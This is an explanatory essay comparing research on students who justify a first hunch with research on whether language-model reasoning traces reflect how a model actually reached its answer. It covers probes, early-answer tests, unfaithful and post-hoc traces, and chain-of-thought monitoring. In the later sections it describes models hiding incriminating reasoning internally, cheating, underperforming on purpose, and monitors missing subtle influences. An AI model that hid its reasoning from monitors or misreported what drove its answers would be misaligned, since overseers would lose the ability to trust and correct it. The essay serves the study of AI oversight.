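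Kellar used the cognitive reflection test to look for evidence that the rest had made an error of reasoning. The test has three short puzzles, each with an appealing wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10. Among students who had passed the screening question, 58% of those who solved two or three puzzles got the target question right, compared with 42% of those who solved one or none. That fits the idea that reconsidering a first thought helps students answer the target question correctly, though students who do well on the puzzles may simply be better at answering questions in general.

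### When equations support a first impression

Another pair of questions, from *Examining the Relationships Among Intuition, Reasoning, and Conceptual Understanding in Physics* (Kryjevskaia, 2019), shows where the supporting arguments come from. The screening question describes a box that stays at rest on a rough surface while a horizontal force of 30 newtons acts on it. The friction must also be 30 newtons, or the box would move. In the target question, a force of 30 newtons acts on each of two identical boxes at rest on different surfaces. The diagram gives the coefficient of static friction, a measure of how well a surface grips, as 0.4 for one box and 0.6 for the other. Students have to compare the friction on the two boxes.

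The friction is 30 newtons on both boxes. With these coefficients, friction on a 10-kilogram box could reach about 39 newtons on one surface and 59 on the other before the box slipped, so neither box is close to slipping. Of 54 students, 81% passed the screening question, and 23% of those got the target question wrong, saying that the box on the rougher surface had more friction. Most of them supported this answer with a course formula for either maximum static friction or the friction on a sliding box. A grader would see a physical law, the right symbols and a conclusion that seems to follow. The formulas are correct, but they apply only to a box that is sliding or about to slip.

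Kryjevskaia tried three ways of getting students to think again, with little effect:

| Version | Students | Passed screening | Of those, missed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 54 | 81% | 23% |
| Asked afterwards what an intuitive thinker would say, and whether they had been one | 53 | 85% | 24% |
| Irrelevant coefficient added to the screening question | 58 | 57% | 24% |
| Screening question asks which information is needed | 224 | 43% | 27% |

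The most striking result is in the last row, where more than a quarter of the students who passed the screening question then missed a question about two boxes at rest. To pass, they had to reject the coefficient as unnecessary for finding the friction on a box at rest. The rows describe different groups of students, and fewer students passed the harder screening questions, so small differences between rows mean little.

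A wrong answer to the target question doesn't show how much thinking went into it. Some students may have written down their first impression and stopped, while others may have analysed the problem just enough to confirm theirs. Rosen and Stetzer, in *Autonomous or analytical*, designed a version of the two-box question that these two groups should answer differently.

### What makes students abandon a wrong answer

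*Exploring and supporting student reasoning in physics by leveraging dual-process theories* (Speirs, Stetzer and colleagues, 2021) tested an explanation for this stubbornness. Dual-process theories hold that people think in two ways, one fast and automatic, the other slow and deliberate. In the paper's version, the fast process produces an answer, and the slow process checks only whether that answer is good enough. If this explanation is right, giving students more facts that support the right answer should do little, because they have no reason to look for another answer. Giving them a reason to doubt their own answer should do more.

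To test this, the researchers asked students to build an argument from a list of true statements by dragging their chosen statements into order and adding words such as "so" and "because". One problem showed a graph of two cars' positions over time and asked when their speeds were equal. A car's speed is the slope of its line, so the speeds are equal when the slopes match. In earlier research with this graph, 40% of students chose the moment when the lines cross, which is when the cars are in the same place. When the lines were parallel and never crossed, 90% answered correctly.

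Some students saw a list that included every statement needed for the right argument, such as the fact that velocity is the slope of a position graph. Others answered the question in the usual format and explained their choice. The two groups' answers didn't differ much. In a separate experiment with the two boxes, every student built an argument from a list, and some students' lists had one extra statement, that the coefficient of friction was irrelevant. The extra statement changed the answers considerably, but only among students who had passed the screening question.

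Telling students that the coefficient is irrelevant comes close to telling them that their answer is wrong, so it is not very surprising that this worked. It is more informative that it didn't help students who lacked the physics. They could see that something was wrong with the obvious answer but had nothing to replace it with. The experiment with the graph is a warning for teachers reading written work, because it shows that students can have every piece of a correct argument in front of them and still not use it to check what they believe.

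Students can also build a good argument for an answer they don't believe. Mays, Stetzer and Lindsey (2021), in *Supporting student construction of alternative lines of reasoning*, told students about two imaginary classmates, one who chose the right answer to the graph problem and one who chose the crossing point. The students had to argue for each classmate's answer and then answer the problem again. Among the 198 who had shown that they knew the physics, correct answers rose from 83% to 91%. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the question a second time.

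Thirty-three of the 198 had got the problem wrong at first. Eighteen of these connected the matching slopes to the cars' speeds when they argued for the right answer. Thirteen of the eighteen then changed their own answer, but the other five did not. For those five, a correct written argument would have been a poor guide to what they thought.

### A sound argument for a lucky hunch

When a student's first impression is right, the habit of looking for supporting arguments produces good work. Santangelo and Kryjevskaia (2023), in *Intuition and Reasoning*, gave 122 students a problem about a block sliding down a ramp. What happens to the friction on the block if the ramp gets steeper? The friction depends on how hard the block presses on the ramp, and for a block of weight W on a ramp at angle θ,

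friction = μ × W × cos θ

where μ is the coefficient for a sliding block. When the angle goes from 20° to 60°, cos θ falls from 0.94 to 0.5, so the friction drops by almost half. Although the students had practised similar problems, only about 16% gave the right answer with correct reasoning.

Several students reached the right answer by different routes. Brian (all names are invented) thought the friction would decrease because the block would be moving faster. That is not a valid reason, and about 20% of the class also reasoned from speed, many of them concluding that friction would increase. Tiana used Newton's laws but wrongly assumed that the net force on the block stayed the same. A careful grader could find both mistakes in the students' written work.

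Clara wrote that the relevant part of gravity would decrease, which would reduce the force between the block and the ramp and therefore the friction. Santangelo and Kryjevskaia would have liked her to specify the part of gravity that acts at right angles to the slope, but the argument is sound. When asked how she had reasoned, she explained that the answer had come first, "so I came up with a formal reason for why that might be true". About 10% of the students made similar comments.

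Clara's method worked because her hunch was right. Dan had the opposite hunch and defended it the same way, citing static and kinetic friction and the tangent of the angle, and got the answer wrong. Santangelo and Kryjevskaia also cite earlier research that found students significantly better at justifying a correct answer they already know than at reasoning their way to it. An exam question that begins "Show that the friction is 12 newtons" is therefore easier than one that asks for the friction, and full marks on it are weaker evidence that the student could have found the answer alone. The same is true of homework done with the answers from the back of the book.

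Sowles, Rosen and Stetzer (2022), in *Using metacognitive prompts to explore student reasoning trajectories*, asked 202 students about their first idea on a physics question, and whether they had started from a gut feeling about the answer or from the physics. They asked as soon as the students had answered the question, which was about two identical rods on ice. Equal forces act on the rods, one at the centre and one further out, and students compare how quickly the rods' centres of mass accelerate. The accelerations are equal because only the force and the mass matter, but the different positions of the forces suggest otherwise. Students counted as correct only if they also gave a sufficient explanation.

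| First idea → submitted answer | Students | Said they started with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 49 | 34.7% |
| Right → wrong | 21 | 47.6% |
| Wrong → right | 35 | 42.9% |
| Wrong → wrong | 97 | 69.1% |

These figures imply that 84 students gave a right answer with a sufficient explanation, and that 32 of them (38%) had started with the answer, compared with 54% of the whole group. Students who gave a right answer and a sufficient explanation were therefore somewhat more likely to have begun with the physics, because those who began with a gut feeling were more often wrong. But a grader could not tell from the 84 explanations which 32 students had started with the answer.

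These findings depend on students' own accounts of their thinking, which may be unreliable. The timing gives some support to their reports of changing their minds, since students who reported doing so took 106 seconds on average to choose an answer, while the others took 64. But it doesn't show whether students began with a gut feeling.

A proof is no worse for having been written after a guess, so a grader checking only whether the argument is valid can ignore all of this. Finding out how the student reached the answer takes evidence beyond the written work. The grader could, for example, ask the student, as these researchers did. It would be unfair to say that Clara didn't reason, since she knew enough physics to justify her hunch and chose to check it.

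### Three ways to find out when a model settled on its answer

Researchers can study how a language model reached its answer without relying on the model's own account. They can interrupt the model, look at the numbers inside it, and change those numbers to see what happens.

The simplest method is the early-answer test, the one that Yu and colleagues used to measure causal importance by cutting traces short. With invented figures for two questions, the probability that a model gives to its original answer at each cut might look like this:

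| Share of the trace kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which planet has the shortest year? | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| A chemistry problem with four steps | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

On the planet question, the model would have given the same answer without writing anything. If the chemistry problem has four options, the model starts with little more than a guess. Something in the third quarter of the trace raises the probability by 0.44, so a researcher would look there for the step that mattered.

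A flat line shows that the model didn't need the written steps, but it may still have used them, because a capable model may be able to do an easy calculation either on the page or internally. Models are also rarely cut off mid-sentence, so the model may answer differently than if it had stopped there on its own. The test measures agreement with the model's own final answer, so it works equally well on right and wrong answers.

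Another method is to read the answer from the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes each word. Researchers record the activations at some point in the trace for a large number of questions, along with the answer the model eventually gave to each. They then train a very simple model, called a probe, to predict the answer from the activations, and test it on new questions. For questions with yes-or-no answers, a probe can be as simple as

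P(yes) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights that the probe learns, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a probability. If the probe can predict the answer before the model has written any reasoning, the information was available at the start.

Even if a probe predicts the answer well, the model may not be using what the probe detects. Suppose that most questions containing the word "never" have the answer no. A probe could learn to detect "never" and predict the answer quite well, even if the model hadn't chosen an answer yet. To rule this out, researchers can add a multiple of w to h to push the model towards yes, or subtract it to push towards no, then let the model continue writing. If the answer changes, and changes much less often when they push equally hard in an unrelated direction, then the probe has found something that affects the answer.

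*Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (2026) combined the last two methods on models trained to follow instructions. Probes predicted the model's answer from its activations at the last token before the reasoning began. Given one question the model would answer yes and one it would answer no, the probes could tell which was which about 90% of the time on most tasks, where guessing would give 50%. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction reversed the model's answer in more than half of the cases, far more often than pushing them in unrelated directions did.

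The traces that followed these pushes are the closest thing in this research to Dan's argument about the ramp. When a push led to a wrong answer, the model sometimes stated true facts and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. At other times it made up facts that supported the conclusion. A process reward model might catch the faulty conclusion, but it would catch the invented facts only if it had the correct information. When the early answer is right, as Clara's was, the trace may contain no error to catch.

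### Easy questions and hard ones

Instruction-following models have had less practice at long reasoning than models trained specifically for it. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tested two of these reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. Both are open-weight, so anyone can download them and inspect their activations. The paper compared a probe, the early-answer test, and a monitor, which was another language model that read the trace so far and tried to predict the first model's answer.

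They used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU covers school, university and professional subjects, and a model can answer many of its questions from memory. GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions that often take several steps. On MMLU, the probe could identify the final answer far earlier in the trace than the monitor could. The answer was in effect already fixed, but the model kept writing as if it were still working it out. The researchers called this part of the trace performative. On GPQA-Diamond the gap was much smaller, and the models' confidence developed as they wrote.

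The researchers then used the probe to stop the models once it indicated high confidence in an answer. This shortened the traces by up to 80% on MMLU and up to 30% on the harder GPQA-Diamond, while accuracy stayed similar.

This contrast fits the fact that traces often left out Anthropic's simple hints but almost always showed METR's complicated clues. Researchers who test only easy questions will tend to conclude that traces play no part in reaching the answer.

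*Reasoning Theater* also contains evidence that some of the most theatrical-looking parts of a trace are real. Reasoning models often write that they have made a mistake and then try something else. A sceptical reader might take this for an imitation of human thinking, but it happened almost exclusively in responses where the probe had detected a large shift in the model's belief about the answer. A written change of mind was therefore a fairly good sign of an actual one, much as the students who reported switching had taken longer to answer. However, a model could also change its mind without writing that it had.

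A trace can influence the answer and still leave out what mattered most. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) tracked models' confidence in their final answers, step by step, on commonsense and analytical questions. Confidence hardly changed in some models but rose during the trace in others, so the later steps still had an effect. But a trace's influence on the answer did not always match its faithfulness. A model could grow more confident with each step in an answer suggested by a cue in the prompt, and never mention the cue. An early-answer test would show that the trace mattered, but a reader would still be misled about why the model chose that answer.

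### Early answers, errors and deceit

An answer that comes early isn't necessarily wrong. Santangelo and Kryjevskaia point out that adults don't work out 3 + 3 in the middle of a longer calculation, and that experts recognise familiar problems at a glance because they have solved so many. They call relying on a first impression "cognitive frugality" and consider it appropriate, even necessary, when the impression rests on well-practised knowledge. In the rod experiment, the students who were right from the start reported the fewest doubts. A model that immediately and correctly names the planet with the shortest year is in a similar position, and the main drawback of the paragraphs it then writes is that they take time and money.

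An early answer isn't necessarily deceptive, either. Suppose a model reviewing a program decides at once that a section is safe because it recognises a standard piece of code. If it then explains why that code is safe, the explanation gives the real grounds for the decision, even though it was written afterward. If the model instead decides that the section is safe because the user sounded confident, the same explanation is misleading, even if every statement in it is true. Both cases would produce a flat line in an early-answer test, so a monitor that treated every early answer as a warning sign would raise many false alarms, most of them on easy questions.

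To find the misleading cases, researchers need evidence that the stated reasons aren't the real ones. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, got this evidence without planting hints or looking inside the model. They asked models a comparison question, such as whether the Danube is longer than the Rhine, and in a separate conversation asked the reverse, whether the Rhine is longer than the Danube. A model that goes by the facts should say yes to one and no to the other. Some models consistently said yes to both, or no to both, and each time wrote a plausible argument for the answer.

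At least one of the two arguments must be wrong, and since both questions are about the same rivers, the model's knowledge of them can't explain both answers. Arcuschin and colleagues found preliminary evidence that the models leaned towards yes or no on certain kinds of question and then produced facts to match. Such a leaning would not appear in any trace. Two small models of the time, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, contradicted themselves in this way on 13% and 7% of question pairs. More capable models did so much less often, with rates of 2.17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

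All of these models are now old, and the trend among them was encouraging. But the low figures are a minimum, because the test detects after-the-fact reasoning only when a model contradicts itself. A model that picked the more famous river both times would pass, even if its traces justified the choice with lengths in kilometres.

### Training on reasoning written backwards

Some developers have had models write reasoning from a known answer so that the reasoning can be used as training material. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced one such method. A model tries to solve a set of problems, writing out its reasoning, and the researchers keep the attempts that end in the right answer. For each problem the model got wrong, they show it the right answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. They then remove the answer from the prompt, train the model on the reasoning as though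 it had solved every problem unaided, and repeat the cycle.

Santangelo and Kryjevskaia describe how students find it easier to argue for a known answer than to discover one, and the method exploits the same weakness in models. Without the backwards step, a model learns only from problems it can already solve. Adding the step raised the score of a model with 6 billion parameters from 68.8% to 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, but only from 10.1% to 10.7% on the GSM8K word problems.

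Keeping only the attempts that reach the right answer is a form of outcome supervision. It is especially weak here because a model that has just seen the answer can state it however poor its reasoning is, so the check removes very little. Some of the examples that remain will resemble Clara's argument, and others will contain "miracle steps" that jump from a wrong equation to a right answer. A model trained on enough examples of the second kind might learn to write reasoning that doesn't lead to the answer it gives, which it had reached in some other way.

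The trained model might also learn to reason properly. Textbook authors usually know the answer before they write a solution, and students still learn from their solutions. When the model gets a new problem, it isn't given the answer and has to write its reasoning first. How its training examples were produced doesn't settle whether it depends on that reasoning, but researchers can investigate this by cutting the new traces short.

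## Thinking aloud as evidence of thinking

Santangelo and Kryjevskaia learned how Clara had reasoned by asking her afterwards. Test designers often want a record made while the student works, so they ask students to think aloud. A student usually practises on an easy task, then works through the test questions while saying whatever comes to mind. The researcher says little except to remind the student to keep talking.

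Researchers then compare the transcript with the reasoning that the question was meant to require. *Think aloud Interviews and Cognitive Labs Overview* (2025), a training module from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), covers two ways to do this, either starting from an existing model of the reasoning or looking for recurring themes. With both methods, researchers need to check that different raters agree.

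A question can fail this check even if its answer key is perfect. Smith (2014), in *Assessments of historical thinking*, studied multiple-choice questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which the US government gives to samples of students across the country. The questions were meant to make students in their last year of high school analyse and interpret history. The 27 students in the study were accomplished, according to the published version, *Cognitive Validity* (2017), but they instead recalled facts, relied on reading comprehension or used test-taking tactics.

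Smith also tested short written questions, which mostly drew out the intended thinking. Multiple-choice versions of the same questions drew out some of it, but also irrelevant reasoning that made the scores harder to interpret.

Testing professionals call this "response process" evidence. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional bodies publish jointly, list it as one of five sources of evidence for validity, along with a test's content, its internal structure, its relation to other measures and the consequences of using it. Padilla and Benítez explain that response processes became an explicit source only in the 1999 edition, after a partial mention in 1985. *Evidence based on Response Processes*, a presentation from NAGB, the board that sets policy for the national assessment, lists "think-aloud protocols" and "show your work" side by side.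 But Zumbo, Maddox and Care report that assessment researchers still don't agree on what response-process data are.

Think-aloud studies have also cast doubt on the cognitive reflection test, which Kellar used to look for students who reconsider their first thoughts. Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Us What You Really Think*, describe an earlier study of the mathematical version in which 77% of correct responses started with the correct answer, so those people hadn't needed to overcome the tempting wrong one. In 39% of the cases where people gave the tempting wrong answer, they had reflected on their first response. Kellar's link between scores on this test and physics answers is therefore weaker evidence about reconsidering than it first appears.

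Byrd and colleagues tried a version made of word puzzles on 201 people. For example, if you overtake the runner in second place, you are now second, though many people initially think you are first. Here the transcripts contradicted the usual interpretation in only 19% to 31% of responses. Unlike an answer sheet, they also showed that some people had seen at least one of the puzzles before. In the in-person study, about 27% of those thinking aloud mentioned this, and they did much better than the rest. The transcripts still needed interpretation, and raters agreed only moderately about who had reconsidered an answer.

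### Voicing a thought and explaining it

Many psychologists have doubted that people can report their own thinking at all. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often don't know what caused their judgements. In one experiment, they asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned the position of the stockings when giving their reasons, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, nearly all said it hadn't.

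In another experiment, some people memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" before naming a detergent. This roughly doubled their chance of answering "Tide", but they tended to explain that Tide was the best-known brand or that they liked the box. Nisbett and Wilson found that people who only read a description of such a study gave much the same reasons as participants did. They concluded that participants had inferred a plausible cause, as an outsider would, instead of observing the real one.

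Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that this evidence didn't discredit thinking aloud. They distinguished between voicing thoughts as they occur and explaining them to a listener. Someone multiplying 17 by 6 might say "sixty, forty-two, a hundred and two", voicing what is already in mind. Putting an image or a number into words may take a little longer, but it shouldn't change the sequence of thoughts. If a listener asks why the person split 17 into 10 and 7, the person has to come up with a reason, which may not have been part of the calculation.

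Nisbett and Wilson had asked for causes. The shoppers may never have thought about the position of the stockings, in which case they had nothing to voice. This is a defense of thinking aloud, but it also limits what a transcript can show, because even an honest speaker can't voice an influence that never became a thought.

If Ericsson and Simon are right, voicing thoughts shouldn't change how well people do, but explaining them might. Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best tested this in 2011 by combining 94 studies that compared people who spoke while working with people who worked silently. The studies had nearly 3,500 participants in total. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero, although people who thought aloud took longer. People who had to describe or explain their thinking did better than those who stayed silent.

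*Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* points out that the average may hide differences between tasks. *Discrepancy between performance and feedback affects mathematics student teachers' self-efficacy* found no sign that thinking aloud changed trainee teachers' mathematics scores, and Byrd and colleagues found no sign that it changed scores on their word puzzles.

In a review of 64 studies described in The Psychologist, prompting students to explain material to themselves improved their learning by 0.55 standard deviations on average. Asking students to explain their reasoning on an exam may therefore produce some of the understanding the exam is meant to measure. But having to give reasons can also make people worse at choosing, if they start looking for the option that is easiest to defend instead of the best one.

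Even if speaking leaves performance unchanged, the transcript may be wrong. *Comparing Eye-Tracking and Verbal Reports in L2 Reading Process Research* distinguishes reactivity, where the method alters the thinking, from poor veridicality, where the report omits thoughts or includes ones that didn't occur. Fox and colleagues' result bears mainly on reactivity.

### When a model has to write its reasoning down

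A language model's trace may resemble either kind of speech. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts traces that are part of the computation with traces that rationalise an answer the model already has. The best argument for reading traces is that, on hard tasks, they have to be part of the computation.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) made this argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, on behalf of a large group of researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations. The argument starts from the transformer, the design that nearly all leading language models use. A transformer processes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and information passes only from earlier layers to later ones. The model can send a late result back to the first layer only by writing a token and then reading it.

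Suppose, to simplify, that a model has 50 layers and that each can do one step of a calculation. If a problem takes 200 steps, each depending on the one before, the model can't finish in a single pass. It has to write down at least three intermediate results. The trace then works like the rough paper a student uses for long division.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that transformers must use their traces as working memory on tasks that are hard enough. They add that people can understand these traces by default, because models learn from human writing and tend to use words as people do. Models also often write out reasoning they don't need. This habit can expose misbehaviour too, but less dependably, because a model could lose it without losing any ability.

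METR's experiment with complicated clues supports the argument about necessity. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the questions were infeasible without the clue, and an automated monitor could almost always detect from the trace that the model was using it. The trace didn't have to be complete, because the monitor was looking for only one fact. In its safety evaluation of GPT-5, METR also used an AI to review the model's reasoning. The review exposed many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

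Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion from experiments in July 2025. The argument also fits the early-answer results, in which models often settled on answers to easy questions before writing much but developed answers to hard ones as they wrote. Even *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026), which argues that models do most of their reasoning internally, accepts that a visible trace can be an essential part of the work when a task requires explicit intermediate steps.

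Korbak and colleagues caution that a model may write down the harmless part of its reasoning and do the incriminating part internally. They also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with important tasks.

### Influences that never become a step

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested the argument directly. In one of their tasks, a model had to choose among ten thyroid conditions from a patient's age, sex, medication and laboratory results. The researchers removed one piece of information at a time and had the model write up to 2,000 new traces for each version of a case. If p₁ is the share of correct diagnoses with the information and p₀ the share without it, then at least this fraction of the correct diagnoses depended on it:

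R = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁

For example, suppose a model makes the correct diagnosis 50% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it doesn't. Then R is (0.5 − 0.4) ÷ 0.5, or 20%. If another language model reads the correct traces and finds that 2% of them use the patient's sex, the influence shows up a tenth as often as it should.

The researchers then kept only the cases in which the model needed its trace. When they made it answer immediately in these cases, it gave the correct diagnosis less than 1% of the time, so it can't have been justifying an answer it already had. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. The model almost never gave either one as a reason in its traces.

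Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model worked out most of the diagnosis in writing and added information such as the patient's sex internally at the end. They took traces that the model had written without the information and found the point where its answer had settled. At that point, they inserted the information into the prompt, kept the reasoning so far unchanged, and made the model answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry, so most of the influence must have come from small changes in how the trace developed.

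This resembles the stocking study. Nisbett and Wilson could detect the effect of position only by counting many shoppers' choices, as Bürger and colleagues could detect the effect of sex only across many traces. Neither method can show whether a particular choice would have been different.

The findings are compatible with METR's. A model that decodes a clue has to spend several steps on it, and those steps appear in the trace, while a patient's sex can influence many steps that are about something else. Bürger and colleagues suspect that traces become reliable when a model must spend enough consecutive steps on whatever the monitor is looking for. If so, a monitor has a good chance of catching an elaborate plan to sabotage a program, but could easily miss a slight preference for one company's products.

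The largest model tested had 31 billion parameters, and all the tasks were harmless, so the percentages may not apply to leading models or to deception. An influence behind nearly a fifth of the correct answers is hard to dismiss as a detail, even though a doctor wouldn't mention every influence on a diagnosis either.

### Useful traces that are wrong

A model may also need its trace even if the trace isn't a valid argument. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained very small models on artificial word problems about quantities such as the number of organs in a salt marsh's manatees. Each sentence of a trace calculates one quantity from earlier ones, so a program can check every step.

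One model trained on valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations nearly always produced valid traces with its correct answers to problems in that range. On problems of 23 operations, 31.6% of its correct answers came with invalid traces. More than half of these invalid traces failed only because a step used the wrong quantities, so a reader who checked just the format and arithmetic would have approved them.

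The researchers also trained models on damaged traces. Some came from a completely different problem, and others had part of their text shuffled. The table shows the percentage of answers that were correct:

| Traces used in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| 10% shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
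| From another problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |

A model that always answered zero would score about 15%. A model that wrote about the wrong problem could still solve short problems internally, but on long ones it did little better than always answering zero. The last row is therefore good evidence for the argument about necessity.

The second row is more troubling, because the model did as well as the one trained on valid traces although none of its own traces passed the check. A trace can fail an automatic check and still be readable, and a person might easily follow a lightly shuffled one. The models also had 124 million parameters and had never learned ordinary language, so they lacked the habits that Korbak and colleagues say make traces understandable.

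Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, found that evidence about a model's internal workings may not help anyone who has only the trace. When three models reasoned about security flaws in software, probes and changes to the activations gave evidence of what the models represented and what affected their answers. Yet a monitor that had the reference answer did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. In tests with hints from an authority, by contrast, the monitor could tell which answers had changed, but seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change.

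Researchers often rely on traces without such evidence. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and Arcuschin (2026) examined 1,000 recent papers and found that about 22% made claims or built systems that would fail if the traces were unfaithful. They still favour using traces for monitoring. They disagree with Korbak and colleagues mostly about whether a trace can serve as an explanation, and much less about whether it is worth reading.

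### How a trace differs from speech

Thinking aloud is trustworthy partly because it has so little effect on performance. If people did much better or worse when they spoke, researchers would worry that they were recording a different kind of thinking. With a model, a large difference is reassuring. The trace becomes part of the model's input as it continues, so if the model fails without the trace and succeeds with it, the trace must be contributing to the answer. If its score stays the same, the trace could just describe a calculation done elsewhere.

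In this respect a trace is more like written working than speech, though the comparison is inexact. A student who writes a line of algebra can usually remember the reason for it, and can carry that reason to the next line without writing it down. A model can also use its earlier internal calculations, but it can't run a long chain of dependent steps without writing.

A model also doesn't have to read its working in order. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026), shuffling the sentences of a finished trace barely lowered accuracy in any of eight model set-ups, although shuffling all the words lowered it much more. A finished trace already contains the intermediate results, so the order may still have mattered while the model was writing it. But the result suggests that a model can use a trace as a collection of useful statements, even if a human reads it as an argument.

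The style of a trace is also weaker evidence than the style of someone's speech. Researchers can tell a person to say what they are thinking without explaining it, and hesitations and half-sentences then suggest that the person has complied. A model's style comes from its training. In Kim and colleagues' chess experiment, a model trained to please a judge began to write as though it were thinking aloud, so that style proves little. Rewarding the content of a trace can further weaken its connection to the model's reasoning.

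*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a language model to rate each reasoning trace for legibility (whether a person could follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer). A post-hoc justification could score well on both, so the ratings are most useful for noticing when traces start to deteriorate.

Researchers have to test each new model to see whether it needs its trace. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) found that Astra, a leading model, works out elementary steps internally and writes down only higher-level reasoning, using far fewer words than other models for comparable reasoning. Models now might be able to decode, without writing any steps, a clue that the models of 2025 had to decode in writing. Developers may also adopt designs that reason at length in numbers instead of words, and Korbak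 and colleagues warn that such models might not need to put any of their thoughts into words.

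## Rote procedure and altered problems

An accurate record of someone's thinking may not show whether they understood the method they used. A student who divides ¾ by ½ while saying "turn it over and multiply" describes the method accurately but may have no idea why it works. The usual way to find out is to change the problem so that the memorised method no longer gives the right answer.

### A geometry class that did well on its exam

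Schoenfeld (1988), in *When Good Teaching Leads to Bad Results*, followed a tenth-grade geometry class of 20 students in upstate New York through the 1983–84 school year. The class was a success by the usual measures. It was orderly, the students paid attention, and they scored in the top 15% on the statewide Regents exam.

Ten of the exam's 100 points were for one of a dozen "required" proofs, which students could memorize beforehand. Two were for a construction, a figure drawn using only a straightedge and compass. Students got full credit for drawing the right arcs with reasonable precision and didn't have to explain why the construction worked. A correct construction drawn inaccurately earned nothing.

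The teacher prepared them accordingly. Students copied each construction into their notebooks as a series of steps, and spent about 90% of the unit's class time practising with their tools. The teacher told them to memorize the constructions "so you don't spend a lot of time thinking about them". The unit test had 25 problems, which left just over two minutes for each.

One lesson dealt with two circles, one that touches all three sides of a triangle and one that passes through all three corners. To find the centre of the second circle, a student draws a line at right angles through the middle of each side. Every point on such a line is equally far from the two ends of that side, so the point where the lines meet is equally far from all three corners. The class didn't discuss this reason. The teacher told students who couldn't remember which construction went with which circle to make a rough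 sketch and see which one looked wrong. A student who used this trick would draw the same arcs as one who knew the reason.

Schoenfeld concluded that students came to see proof as a way to confirm what a teacher already knew, not as a way to discover anything. When they had to find a construction, they guessed and checked whether the drawing looked right. In earlier interviews, Schoenfeld had given college students a proof problem whose result determined the answer to a construction problem. After solving the proof problem, nearly a third began the construction problem with a guess that contradicted what they had just proved.

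Students also learned to care about the form of a proof. They had to write it in two columns, with statements on the left and reasons on the right, and lost substantial credit if they didn't. In one recorded lesson, the class spent 37 minutes on students' work on the board, including 22 minutes discussing its form. Some students solved a proof problem in two or three minutes and then took 10 to 15 minutes to write it out "properly".

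Schoenfeld attributed these beliefs directly to the teaching, but the evidence that students held them is better than the evidence that teaching caused them. The eleven other classes in the study had much the same teaching, so Schoenfeld had no contrasting class, and students may have brought some of the beliefs from earlier years. Whatever the cause, students could earn the marks for a construction without knowing why it worked.

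### A pupil with the wrong rules

Students can also make good progress with rules that are wrong. *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes Benny, a twelve-year-old whose teacher considered him one of her best mathematics pupils. His school used Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI), a programme in which pupils worked alone through printed exercises at their own pace. An aide marked their answers against a key, and they needed 80% to move on. Benny had used the programme since second grade and was among the pupils who had completed the most units.

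Erlwanger was visiting the class to help struggling pupils, but began talking to Benny as well. To turn a fraction into a decimal, Benny added the top and bottom numbers and then put in a decimal point, so 2/10 became 1.2. Under this rule, 4/11 and 11/4 are both 1.5, which didn't bother him. When he added or multiplied decimals, he ignored the points at first, then gave his answer as many decimal places as the numbers in the question had in total.

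| Question | Benny's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| .7 × .5 | .35 | .35 |
| .2 × .3 × .4 | .024 | .024 |
| .3 + .4 | .07 | .7 |
| .44 + .44 | .0088 | .88 |

This rule is correct for multiplication, so a teacher who checked a page of Benny's multiplication would find right answers and valid working. If she asked how he placed the decimal point, he would describe the standard method. She would have to change the multiplication sign to a plus sign to discover that he didn't know what the digits stood for.

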